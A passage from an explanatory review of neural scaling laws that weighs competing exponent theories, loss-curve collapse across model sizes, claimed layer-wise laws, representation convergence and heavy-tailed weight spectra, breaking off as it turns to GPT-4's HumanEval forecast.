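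Nor can 0.141 or 0.185 be compared directly with one third, because the formula describes the loss above its floor, while Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes to the whole loss. On such axes, the slope equals the exponent of the reducible loss multiplied by the share of the loss that is reducible. If half of the loss is reducible, an exponent of one third appears as a slope of one sixth, or 0.167, which lies between the two predictions. The measurements may therefore conflict with Liu and Gore's much less than they appear to. But if the true exponent were one third for both texts, it would be a remarkable coincidence that u/(2r) predicted both slopes.

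### Power laws from data that have none

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) provide evidence that fits neither view well. They generated a random network of about 8,000 points joined by about 53,000 links, then produced sequences by moving from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. Neither the frequencies of the points nor the probabilities of the moves followed a power law. Yet the reducible loss of two-layer transformers trained to predict the next point fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75. The researchers derived an exponent of 1 for a program that simply counts the moves.

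A scaling law can therefore arise without a power law in the data, as Liu and Gore maintain. But the exponent for model size varied with the training text and method. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on simplified versions of English. The simplest preserved only how often one token follows another, and others were generated by small transformers. The model-size exponent was 0.98 on the simplest version, 0.55 on text from a one-layer transformer, and about 0.5 on text from a two-layer transformer and on real web text. The data exponent stayed near 0.5 throughout. The model-size exponent on real text was lower, about 0.35, when the initial weights and learning rates depended on width in the usual way.

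These experiments bear directly on the width law because the depth was fixed. In the runs with the usual method, the width increased 32-fold but the number of parameters increased only about 60-fold, because many parameters were in the embeddings, which grow in proportion to width. If the reducible loss fell as 1/width, the exponent for parameters would be about 0.84, more than twice the measured value. Liu and Gore could reply that their law is for large models and that two layers are too few. That may be right, but it leaves open how large a model has to be for the law to apply.

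### What the renormalization group derives

Physicists used the renormalization group to establish which details of a material matter. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) applies it to networks much simpler than a language model. These networks are so wide that the outputs of many separately trained copies nearly follow a Gaussian distribution (bell curve), and they are trained to minimise squared error instead of using softmax.

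They also assume power laws in the data. Suppose we rank the independent patterns a network can learn from easiest to hardest. The ease of learning pattern k is proportional to k^−(1+a), and an unlearned pattern k adds an error proportional to k^−(1+b). With P examples, the network learns roughly the first P^(1/(1+a)) patterns. The errors from the rest add up to a total that falls as P^(−b/(1+a)), as long as b is not too large. The data therefore help set the exponent through both a and b. *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2024) had already recovered scaling laws of this kind.

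Peraza Coppola and colleagues then add a small correction that can represent the effect of finite width or a change to the loss function. They remove the hardest patterns a few at a time and rescale after each removal, much as Kadanoff replaced spins with blocks. This lets them classify corrections as relevant or irrelevant. They find that with enough data the networks approach the behaviour of infinitely wide networks.

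This derivation explains why some details of a network stop mattering, and the resulting universality resembles the kind that Cagnetta and colleagues propose, with exponents that depend on the data. It does not refute Liu and Gore, because their mechanism requires softmax to be strongly nonlinear and this theory treats nonlinearity as a small correction. Peraza Coppola and colleagues also point out the more basic difficulty that data sets and neural networks have no agreed definition of scale, whereas physicists can coarse-grain a magnet by distance.

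### Why better fits may not settle it

The Chinchilla runs alone have given data exponents of 0.28, 0.30, 0.34 and 0.37. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size separately, they got values mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.41. Their separate fits had about a sixth of the squared error of the standard formula, partly because they had many more adjustable constants.

An exponent of 0.28 leaves 52.5 percent of the reducible loss after a tenfold increase in scale, and an exponent of one third leaves 46.4 percent. That difference would be easy to see if anyone knew the floor, but a fit can hide it by adjusting the floor and the coefficient. Consider two curves:

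L = 1.80 + 0.80·x^(−1/3)

L = 1.70 + 0.90·x^(−0.28)

Both start at 2.60 when x = 1 and reach 2.17 when x = 10. Between those points they differ by less than 0.01, about the precision of the reconstructed Chinchilla losses. At x = 1,000 they give 1.88 and 1.83, a difference large enough to measure, but that is 100 times the scale of the largest run in the fit.

### Early and late training

Liu and Gore suggest that each theory could be right at a different stage of training. Early on, a model's predictions are fairly flat, softmax is only weakly nonlinear, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become peaked and the exponent becomes one third. They note that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 match the early training of language models and that the loss falls more steeply later.

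The idea is plausible, and physics has a precedent in magnets that change from Heisenberg to Ising exponents near the critical point, but it is not yet a derivation. With flat targets, the one-layer network's loss fell roughly exponentially, so another theory has to explain the early power law. Cagnetta and colleagues also tuned each model to get the lowest loss it could from a limited amount of text, rather than stopping training early.

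Another possibility is that the two groups are measuring different things. Liu and Gore's time exponent describes one model as training continues, after subtracting the floor. Cagnetta and colleagues compare the best models for different amounts of text, without subtracting a floor. Hestness and colleagues found the same split in translation, where the exponents were close to one third for networks of fixed size but much lower when they chose the best size for each amount of data. Liu and colleagues cite the fixed-size exponents as early signs of the one-third law but do not discuss the lower one.

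Artificial languages would allow a cleaner test. Researchers can build them from hierarchical grammars, controlling u and r separately, and because they know the rules, they could calculate the floor instead of fitting it. Suppose they made two languages with equally predictable next tokens, but with u/(2r) equal to 0.1 in one and 0.2 in the other. They would train the same large transformer on each in a single pass, keeping the learning rate and batch size constant so that time and data grew together.

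Cagnetta and colleagues' formula implies that a 100-fold increase in data would leave 63 percent of the reducible loss in the first language and 40 percent in the second. Liu and Gore's formula implies that it would leave about 22 percent in each. If the exponent changes during training, the two curves should start with different slopes and both steepen towards one third as the spread of the model's scores passes the threshold where its predictions become peaked.

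A second set of runs could train repeatedly on the same text. Liu and Gore think pre-training is limited mainly by the number of steps, so a model with enough varied data could keep improving by training on text it has already seen. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, the number of distinct tokens limits the usable context, so the loss should level off however long training continues.

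## Loss curves that coincide after rescaling

Two fits with different exponents can match the same losses equally well, so fitted exponents are a poor way to tell whether models behave alike. Data collapse compares whole curves instead. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) rescaled the training curves of small networks of different sizes and found that they coincided almost exactly. This is the closest result in deep learning to data collapse in physics, but it compares sizes within one family of models, whereas the fluid plot showed five substances on one curve.

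### Rescaling a training curve

Qiu and colleagues trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict either the brightness of each pixel in small greyscale images from the pixels before it, or the next move in records of chess games. They also trained fully connected networks, which have no attention, to reproduce an artificial function made of many waves. Within each task, the main experiments varied the network's width and kept the number of layers fixed.

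A larger model trains for longer and reaches a lower loss, so the raw curves lie in different parts of the plot. The rescaling has four steps:

1. Estimate the compute-optimal training length for each size. Qiu and colleagues used runs with a constant learning rate, averaged over five random seeds (a seed sets the initial weights and sometimes the order of the data).
2. Fit a power law plus a constant to the final losses. The constant, L0, is the estimated irreducible loss.
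3. Replace the number of training tokens with x, the fraction of training completed.
4. Subtract L0 from every loss and divide by what remains at the end of that run.

The rescaled loss is therefore

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L0) / (L(1) − L0)

Every rescaled curve equals 1 at x = 1, whatever the model does, so only agreement earlier in training is informative.

### Supercollapse

Qiu and colleagues measured that agreement with the collapse deviation, the standard deviation of the rescaled losses across sizes and seeds, divided by their mean. They compared it with a noise floor, the variation between seeds in the reducible loss of a single model size, also as a fraction of its mean. With a constant learning rate, the two were about equal for most of training, so changing the model's size added little variation to the rescaled losses beyond what changing the seed produced.

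When the learning rate decayed to zero, the collapse deviation fell below the noise floor, in some cases for the whole second half of training. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse. Models of different sizes can agree more closely than copies of the same model because the two measures treat noise differently. Suppose an unlucky seed leaves a run's reducible loss 2 percent too high from the middle of training to the end. Dividing by the run's own final loss removes that 2 percent from the rescaled curve, but the noise floor still includes it. The only noise left at a point x on the rescaled curve is what the run picks up between x and the end, and a low learning rate adds little. If Qiu and colleagues had divided by the average final loss for each size, the collapse deviation would have been about as large as the noise floor.

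### Why size cancels

The collapse follows from a formula much like Hoffmann and colleagues'. Let t be the number of training tokens and p the number of parameters, in units that make both coefficients equal to 1:

L = L0 + t^−m + p^−n

As with their formula, the best split of a fixed compute budget is where the benefit of a slightly larger model cancels the harm from less data, so m·t^−m = n·p^−n. If we write r for n/m, this becomes t^−m = r·p^−n at the end of training.

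After a fraction x of training, the first term is x^−m times its final value. The reducible loss is then p^−n·(r·x^−m + 1), and at the end it is p^−n·(r + 1). Dividing one by the other removes p:

ℓ(x) = (r·x^−m + 1) / (r + 1)

If both exponents are one third, r is 1. After one eighth of training, x^(−1/3) is 2, so the rescaled loss is 1.5. The table shows this calculation for two invented models, the second with eight times the parameters and eight times the data.

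| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Data term after one eighth of training | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Size term | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Reducible loss after one eighth | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Reducible loss at the end | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Rescaled loss after one eighth | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The estimate of L0 has to be accurate. If it is 0.10 too low, every entry for the reducible loss rises by 0.10, and the rescaled losses become 1.33 and 1.25. In Qiu and colleagues' image models, subtracting a constant far from L0 also broke the collapse.

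The derivation does not require the exponents to be one third. Hoffmann and colleagues' original exponents, 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, also give the same rescaled loss for every model size, 1.43 after one eighth of training. Collapse within a family therefore follows from additive power laws and a suitable training length. It would occur even if every family had its own exponents, so it is not evidence for Liu and Gore's proposal that language models share them. Qiu and colleagues note that different data sets, architectures and training algorithms gave different curves.

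Qiu and colleagues proved that if a family's rescaled loss curves coincide exactly, its lowest reducible loss at each level of compute must follow a power law. The proof does not cover learning rates that decay to zero, the case in which they saw the curves coincide most closely.

### Learning rates and training lengths

The formula for ℓ(x) describes training at a constant learning rate. Lowering the learning rate reduces the random jitter in the parameters, so the loss drops further towards the end of training. Each learning-rate schedule that Qiu and colleagues tried had its own curve, and the rescaled loss curves of models of different sizes collapsed onto it.

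Qiu and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which jitter adds a loss proportional to the learning rate times the variance of the gradient, the estimate of how each parameter should change. In their experiments, the ratio of that variance to the reducible loss depended on x but hardly on network size. Changing the schedule therefore multiplies every model's reducible loss by roughly the same factor at each x. With one fitted constant, this model predicted the image models' losses well across schedules, sizes and training lengths. The explanation is still incomplete, because including a smaller term from the derivation sometimes made the predictions worse, and they could not explain why the noise in the image models follows the reducible loss rather than the total loss.

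Poor tuning breaks the collapse. For the chess models, the best training length grew as p^1.02. Scaling training length as p^1.2 instead made the final losses only slightly worse but visibly separated the rescaled curves. In the fully connected networks, using one learning rate at every width also separated the curves, even among small networks whose final losses were almost identical. The rescaled curves are therefore a more sensitive check on tuning than the final losses.

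However, coinciding curves do not show that the training length is best. Training every model for twice its compute-optimal length only changes the constant r, so the curves still coincide, at a slightly different height.

### Celerity and Llama 2

Qiu and colleagues asked for tests on larger models in which width, depth, batch size and other settings change together. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran such a test at the chip company Cerebras and reported it in *Scaling with Collapse*. They trained Celerity, a family of five language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter. They also analysed about 600 curves from other models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters.

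They found that three things must match across sizes: the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter, and a quantity they call the timescale,

τ = 1/(η·λ·T)

where η is the peak learning rate, T is the number of steps, and λ is the weight decay, which sets how strongly each step shrinks the parameters towards zero. Roughly, τ is the fraction of training over which the optimiser averages its updates. In models with 610 million parameters, changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the batch size altered the shape of the curve in the same way if it altered τ by the same amount.

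The loss curves of Meta's Llama 2 models do not collapse onto one another. Meta trained every size on about 2 trillion tokens, or roughly 290 per parameter for the smallest model and 29 for the largest, and τ varied as well. The derivation requires the training length to grow with the model, so this is not a counterexample. Developers often train small models for longer to save on running costs, so the lack of collapse does not mean that Meta trained the models badly.

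The Celerity curves coincided closely at 80 tokens per parameter. At 20, they differed slightly near the start, probably because warm-up took up a different share of each model's training. At 234, the larger models' curves departed from the common curve late in training. These models' loss on the training text fell more than expected, while their loss on held-out text stayed in line with projections.

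The rescaled curves were most useful for detecting a fault in training. During the first attempt to train the 1.8-billion-parameter model at 234 tokens per parameter, the smoothed loss began to rise after 90 percent of training. Comparing the loss with the rescaled curve of the 500-million-parameter model showed that the problem had begun near 60 percent, when the job restarted on a different allocation of hardware. Bergsma and colleagues traced it to a numerical error in the code that computes the loss, which occurred only when the hardware processed the data in batches of certain sizes. They fixed the code and restarted from before the divergence, and the new run closely followed the smaller model's curve.

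A monitor of this kind has to work before anyone knows the final loss, so Bergsma and colleagues chose the value that best aligned the new curve with the smallest model's between 25 and 50 percent of training. The same idea can save compute in tuning. Using curve shapes fitted to 111-million-parameter models, they could choose a nearly optimal weight decay after 10 percent of training for a 3.3-billion-parameter model and after 30 percent for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

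All of these uses require only that a small model's loss curve predict the curve of a larger model trained by the same recipe, even if the curve isn't universal. There is good evidence that it does.

### The constant to subtract

Bergsma and colleagues divided the total loss by its final value without subtracting anything, because this aligned their curves best. They do not know why it did, and their own explanation of the collapse uses the reducible loss.

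Part of the answer may be that dividing total losses makes any disagreement look smaller. If L0 is 2 for the two models in the table above, their total losses after one eighth of training are 1.045 and 1.024 times their final values. The curves are only 2 percent apart at that point, even though they do not coincide. A close match between total losses is therefore weaker evidence than a close match between reducible losses.

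This matters for the one comparison that resembles the fluid plot. At 20 tokens per parameter, Celerity's curves roughly matched those of the earlier Cerebras models, even though the two families differ in architecture, vocabulary and data mix. The result is interesting, but families with moderately different exponents could also roughly match, especially with the irreducible loss left in.

### Image generators and a 2.8-trillion-parameter model

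In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for collapse in diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images. They used six models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters and, like Qiu and colleagues, subtracted an estimated irreducible loss. The rescaled curves came together within the first 15 percent of training. Only the three smallest models, up to 250 million parameters, had enough seeds for a comparison with the noise floor, and the deviation between their curves stayed at or below that floor. The losses were so noisy that the researchers had to smooth them first, which makes this a less demanding test than the one on chess games.

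Training at any fixed multiple of the compute-optimal length would produce a collapse, so the collapse does not establish Chickering and colleagues' conclusion that their models are at or near that length. Their direct comparisons of loss at equal compute are better evidence for their estimate that the optimal length is 200 image tokens per parameter.

In the largest test so far, *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained language models with up to 7 billion parameters and models of text and images with up to 14 billion. They changed the rescaling by measuring training time from a later starting point, usually a few hundred steps in, and by subtracting from the loss whichever constant makes the curves agree best.

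With these changes, Bu and colleagues used models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters to predict the whole loss curve of the 7-billion-parameter model with an average error of 0.16 percent. The error was 1.06 percent with the estimated irreducible loss and no delay. The collapse is less surprising because the constants were chosen to improve it, but the 7-billion-parameter run tests those constants on a larger model. The theory behind the new curve is less secure. It uses a formula from the study of much simpler optimisation problems, and Bu and colleagues acknowledge that the curves coincide only if one combination of its coefficients stays about the same as models grow.

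They then applied the method to MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active for any one token. They fitted the curve's shape to smaller Microsoft models, with an estimated 0.7 to 7 billion active parameters, and to the first 3 of MAI-Base-2's 95 saved checkpoints. The forecast covered a roughly 130-fold increase in compute. It stayed within 0.68 percent of the losses at the remaining checkpoints and was within 0.3 percent at the end.

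The final loss in this forecast comes from a scaling law that Microsoft had already fitted, so the collapse supplied only the loss curve leading up to it. Under that law, the final loss is about 0.80, of which 0.70 is irreducible, so a 0.3 percent error in the total is about 2 percent of the reducible part. That is still accurate for such a long extrapolation. But Bu and colleagues made the forecast after the run finished, which is a weaker test than publishing it beforehand.

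It is also unsettled which models the collapse applies to. Bu and colleagues recommend models of at least 1 billion parameters when training on 100 tokens per parameter. Yet they also report collapse in a public collection of models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, trained at that ratio on 25 data sets. On one of those data sets, the average error was between 0.3 and 1.3 percent, depending on the text used for testing, and the largest errors were 3 to 7 percent. Either the recommended minimum is higher than necessary or the collapse in small models is only approximate.

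These results also show loss curves collapsing within each of two model families, even though the families have different exponents. In Microsoft's scaling law, the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.177, close to Liu and Gore's one sixth. In Bu and colleagues' own language models, the fitted exponent is −0.091. Halving the reducible loss would take about 50 times as much compute in the first family and about 2,000 times as much in the second. Some of that difference may come from errors in the two estimated loss floors.

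## Claimed laws across layers and representations

Researchers have also claimed universal laws for the inside of a network, including two by Hangfeng He and Weijie Su about its layers. According to their 2023 law of equi-separation, each layer of a classification network improves the separation between classes by the same factor. *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (He and Su, 2024) makes a similar claim about language models and calls the pattern universal.

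### Equal steps from layer to layer

Each layer of a language model produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in a text. He and Su took the vectors from one layer at a time and fitted a linear regression that predicts the next token from them. They measured its error with the prediction residual:

PR = Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the next token's number in the model's vocabulary list, ŷ is the regression's prediction, and ȳ is the average of y. PR is 1 if the vectors are useless for this prediction and 0 if the prediction is perfect. The law, which He and Su call equi-learning, is

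PR at layer l ≈ ρ^(l−1) × PR at layer 1

so each layer multiplies the residual by the same factor ρ, which is a little below 1. The logarithm of PR should therefore fall in a straight line with depth.

He and Su tested versions of the transformers GPT, Llama, Mistral and phi, as well as RWKV and Mamba, which have different architectures. In their main results, the correlation between layer number and the logarithm of PR was between about −0.98 and −0.999. Training produces this pattern, which became clear in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model after about 8,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

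Very different architectures show the same form, even though the training objective depends directly only on the last layer's output. Equi-learning is a claim about this form and not about the factor ρ, which varies with the architecture, the training data, the depth and the length of training. Larger models in a family tend to have a ρ closer to 1, although they reduce PR by more in total.

Even the geometric form of the decline is uncertain. GPT-1 has 12 layers and a ρ of about 0.993, so PR falls by only 7 percent between the first layer and the last. Over such a short range, a geometric decline differs from a straight line with the same endpoints by at most 0.07 percent of the starting value. GPT-1's correlation of −0.997 implies that the measurements scatter around the fitted line by about 0.2 percent, which is more than enough to hide that difference. A PR that fell by exactly equal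 amounts at each layer would give a correlation stronger than −0.999. The result is good evidence that PR declines steadily in GPT-1, but it doesn't show that each layer removes an equal fraction.

### Predicting a token's number

A more serious problem is that the regression's target is the next token's number in the vocabulary. If the next token is number 5,000, a prediction of 5,001 counts as almost perfect even if that token is an unrelated word, while a prediction of 30,000 counts as a bad miss even if that token is a close synonym. Low numbers do tend to belong to common tokens, because the usual way of building a vocabulary merges the most common pairs of characters first. PR may therefore partly measure how well a layer predicts whether the next token is common or rare.

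When He and Su shuffled the vocabulary, PR still tended to fall with depth, but the straight line became much less clear. A model's predictions do not depend on how we number the tokens, so a law about prediction should not depend on it either. This law does, which makes the numbering a relevant detail in the physicists' sense.

The strength of the correlation also depends on the choice of text. He and Su had eight collections of text and, unless they stated otherwise, used whichever gave the strongest correlation for each model. With RedPajama, one of the other collections, the law was unclear in all four models they showed. So the published correlations are closer to the best of eight attempts than to a typical result.

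BERT, RoBERTa and T5 learn by filling in missing text instead of predicting the next token. None of them followed the law when He and Su tested next-token prediction. When they tested each model on its own training task, BERT and RoBERTa followed the law noisily and T5 did not follow it at all. He and Su suggest these results may support next-token prediction as a training method. That conclusion seems premature, because T5 also has a different architecture and no theory predicts where the law should fail.

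He and Su also infer that a model achieves half of its predictive ability by its middle layer, but this holds only if we define ability as the logarithm of PR. In GPT-1, PR at the last layer is still 93 percent of its value at the first. The complete model predicts text far better than one might expect from that figure, because it scores each token separately instead of placing the whole vocabulary on one numerical scale.

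### Three phases in eight models

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, describe work divided less evenly between layers. They studied eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a translation that adjusts the layer's vectors so that the model's output step can convert them into next-token predictions. They found the directions in which each translation makes its largest corrections, and measured how similar these directions are in neighbouring layers.

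The similarity rises in the early layers, stays roughly level through the middle, and falls near the end. Lombardo and colleagues divide the layers into three phases at the two bends in this curve. On average, the phases contain 20, 59 and 21 percent of the layers. Most of the extra layers in deeper models belong to the middle phase. Lombardo and colleagues interpret the three phases as proposing candidates for the next token, choosing among them, and putting the chosen token in a form that the output step can use.

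Other measurements on the same models give different results. The table shows how often a layer's top-ranked token matches the complete model's final choice.

| Measurement | First phase | Middle phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of neighbouring layers' directions | Rises | Roughly level | Falls |
| Final token ranked first, with translation | About 20% to 35% | Rises to about 56% | Keeps rising |
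| Final token ranked first, without translation | About 1% | 3% to 10% | 30% to 50% |

With the translation, the prediction improves smoothly from layer to layer. Without it, the layers seem to contain almost no information about the final token until the last fifth of the model. Both results are correct, but the translated score measures how much information about the final token a layer contains, while the untranslated score measures how much of that information is already in the output format.

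The three phases also depend partly on the method. Lombardo and colleagues assumed two breakpoints, one in each half of the network, so their procedure would divide any smooth hump into three parts. They found that single-peaked curves fit the similarity profiles well, but such curves need not contain distinct phases. Separate measurements provide better support. For example, the number of directions that the vectors occupy peaks near the first boundary in most models, and the layers' updates become much larger in the last phase. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is still correlational, and it comes from two model families of similar design.

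These results count against He and Su's broader conclusion that every layer is equally important in forming the prediction. They do not refute equi-learning itself, because Lombardo and colleagues used other models and did not measure PR. Layers that contribute equally on one measure can still differ considerably on another. The same caution applies to the proposed 1/depth law, which concerns the loss of whole models.

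### A constant factor derived for linear networks

*A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (Gawade, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) does derive a constant factor per layer for one kind of network, classifiers whose layers only multiply and add, with no nonlinear step between them. Its measure, V, is the variability within classes divided by the variability between classes. A lower V means that examples of the same class lie closer together relative to the distance between classes.

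The theory calculates the most probable network, given the training data and a random distribution of possible weights. It follows the products between the vectors of every pair of training examples, and splits them into a within-class part and a between-class part. Each layer multiplies each part by some factor. A companion quantity, which carries information about the labels backwards from the output, changes by the same factor in the opposite direction. The product of the two is therefore the same at every layer. Since that product determines the factor, the factor is also the same at every layer, and

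V after l layers = V at the input × q^l

where q is the factor for the within-class part divided by the factor for the between-class part.

For a network of width N, q is approximately 1 − r/N, where r depends on the data and the design. If r is 8 and N is 256, about 97 percent of V remains after one layer and about 60 percent after 16. Doubling both the width and the depth leaves nearly the same percentage, because the overall reduction in wide networks depends only on the ratio of depth to width.

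This is a real mechanism with explicit assumptions. The most restrictive is that swapping two examples of the same class, or two whole classes, leaves the pattern of similarities among the inputs unchanged. Real data sets do not have this symmetry, and Gawade and colleagues state that the law does not hold for general sampled data. Trained linear networks followed the predicted factor after a slower start. In a small nonlinear network, V fell more steeply in the deeper layers than the theory predicted.

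The derivation makes equi-separation in classifiers more plausible, but it gives little support to equi-learning in language models, which uses a different measure that has no derivation. When He and Su applied a measure of class separation closely related to the one used for classifiers to language models, treating each possible next token as a class, they found a decline but no clear law. They suggest that this is because the vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions and because the same context can precede different tokens.

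### Whether models come to share representations

Another kind of universality claim comes from comparing whole models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, including images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real objects.

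Researchers cannot compare two models' vectors number by number, because the models may have different widths and arrange the same information differently. Huh and colleagues compared nearest neighbours instead. They gave images to a vision model and the images' captions to a language model. For each image-caption pair, they listed the other pairs whose images were nearest in the vision model and those whose captions were nearest in the language model. The score is the average share of pairs that the two lists have in common.

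Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also agreed more with one another. But the highest agreement score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16 out of 1, which means the two models disagreed about most neighbours. This is still far above chance, since unrelated models would score about 0.01 with lists of 10 neighbours drawn from 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

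Huh and colleagues also propose a mechanism for the agreement between vision and language models. Some training methods place two observations close together if they occur together more often than chance. If images and sentences were both complete records of the same events, the same things would occur together in both, and these methods would learn the same similarities from either. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical argument holds only if no information is lost, and real captions leave out most of what an image contains. They did find that more detailed captions gave higher agreement, which is consistent with their explanation.

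Models may also converge for a less interesting reason, because researchers tend to copy one another's designs and aim for human-like performance. This makes the comparison with physics harder to defend. Fluids and magnets share critical exponents despite having little in common at small scales, whereas many of the models being compared are already similar, since they are transformers trained on data from the internet.

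### Allowing for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the evidence for convergence depends on the similarity measure. A common alternative to counting neighbours is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one model with how similar the same pair is in the other.

CKA can be high for unrelated models. In a space with many more dimensions than there are inputs, random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Each input is then similar only to itself in both models, and this shared pattern raises CKA, so wider models score higher by chance. Depth has a similar effect because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score.

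Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that they no longer matched the images, and repeating the whole calculation many times. If τ is a score that the shuffled data rarely exceed, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and any negative result becomes zero. Suppose a small model has s = 0.50 and τ = 0.30, and a large one has s = 0.60 and τ = 0.50. The original score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.29 to 0.20.

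Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement of inputs. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

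Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration can remove a real trend. The threshold τ comes mainly from the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the highest actual score. The table shows the correlation between language-model size and the best CKA score over all layers.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
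|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held only in Pythia, the one family where the original score grew faster than the highest chance score. When Shi and colleagues compared only the middle layers, or only the last layers, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. Their explanation is incomplete. They expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the best pair, but it still reversed. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically convincing trend.

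Even the result for neighbours depends on how the vectors are prepared. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme values in the vectors before comparing them. When Shi and colleagues skipped that step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap changed from 0.84 to −0.92. Whether models converge globally is unsettled. The evidence for local convergence is stronger, but claims about it also need to state the procedure used.

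### How close a neighbour has to be

Agreement between vision and language models also depends on the number of test images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke et al., 2026) found that agreement about the 10 nearest neighbours collapses on large test sets. In a small set, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so both models choose it. In a large set, the vision model may choose a car in the same pose while the language model chooses a caption about the same make of car.

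Shi and colleagues measured this effect by increasing the test set from 256 images to 16,384. The median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from 2.3 times the chance level to about 14 times. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of images, the overlap stayed almost constant. The models' representations seem to match on broad groups of images and much less on fine distinctions within them.

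Another proposal is that models share an overall structure of relationships but not exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) supports this with spanning trees, which connect all the inputs using the shortest possible total length of links. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links shared by two models' trees join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little evidence beyond neighbour overlap. They also tested whether one model's distances are a stretched version of the other's, with the order unchanged. Such stretching explained almost none of the disagreement that remained after a simple linear adjustment.

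*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines how representations affect a model's output. For each word, it finds the direction in a layer's vector space that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word or, in an image classifier, to choose the matching class. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps one model's directions onto another's, including those for words left out of the fit. Rotating a word's direction into the space that an image generator uses for text changes the object in the picture.

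This test is more demanding than a similarity score because it includes predictions for new words and an intervention. The result also suggests more than local agreement, since a rotation preserves every distance and angle. But the agreement is approximate and concerns directions for words and classes, so it does not settle the dispute over how models arrange images and captions.

Simon and colleagues list common representations among deep learning's universal phenomena and give critical phenomena as the counterpart in physics. The comparison is premature because researchers have yet to agree on what two models with "the same representation" must have in common, whereas physicists know which exponents two systems in the same universality class must share.

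### Heavy-tailed weights

*Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, 2019) uses "universality" in another sense. It studies the eigenvalues of a layer's weights, which measure how strongly the layer stretches vectors in different directions. In trained networks, the number of large eigenvalues often falls off roughly as a power law, a pattern called a heavy tail. The term "universality" comes from random matrix theory, where large matrices can have the same eigenvalue statistics even if their entries follow different distributions. Universality in this sense allows the exponent to vary between networks, and Martin and Mahoney use the differences to predict which networks are better. The theory doesn't fit trained networks exactly, because their weights can have heavy-tailed eigenvalues without having heavy-tailed entries. *Why Heavy-Tailed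 Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier measures made strong predictions in tests comparing image models within the same group, but lacked a rigorous statistical justification. It derives a related measure from the last layer's weights and finds that it tracks test accuracy in image classifiers and in the Pythia and Qwen3.5 language models. Mahoney co-wrote this paper too, so it is not an independent test. The measure could still be useful for comparing models whose training data are secret, which does not require a universal law.

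## From training loss to performance on tasks

Developers forecast a model's quality from its loss more often than from its weights. But loss is only a proxy for abilities such as answering questions or writing programs, which researchers test with downstream tasks. Loss predicts scores on those tasks much less reliably than compute predicts loss.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success in predicting both loss and performance on a downstream task. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used this fit to forecast very accurately the model's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data.

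The downstream task was HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. OpenAI extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using the formula

−(average of log pass rate) = α·C^−k

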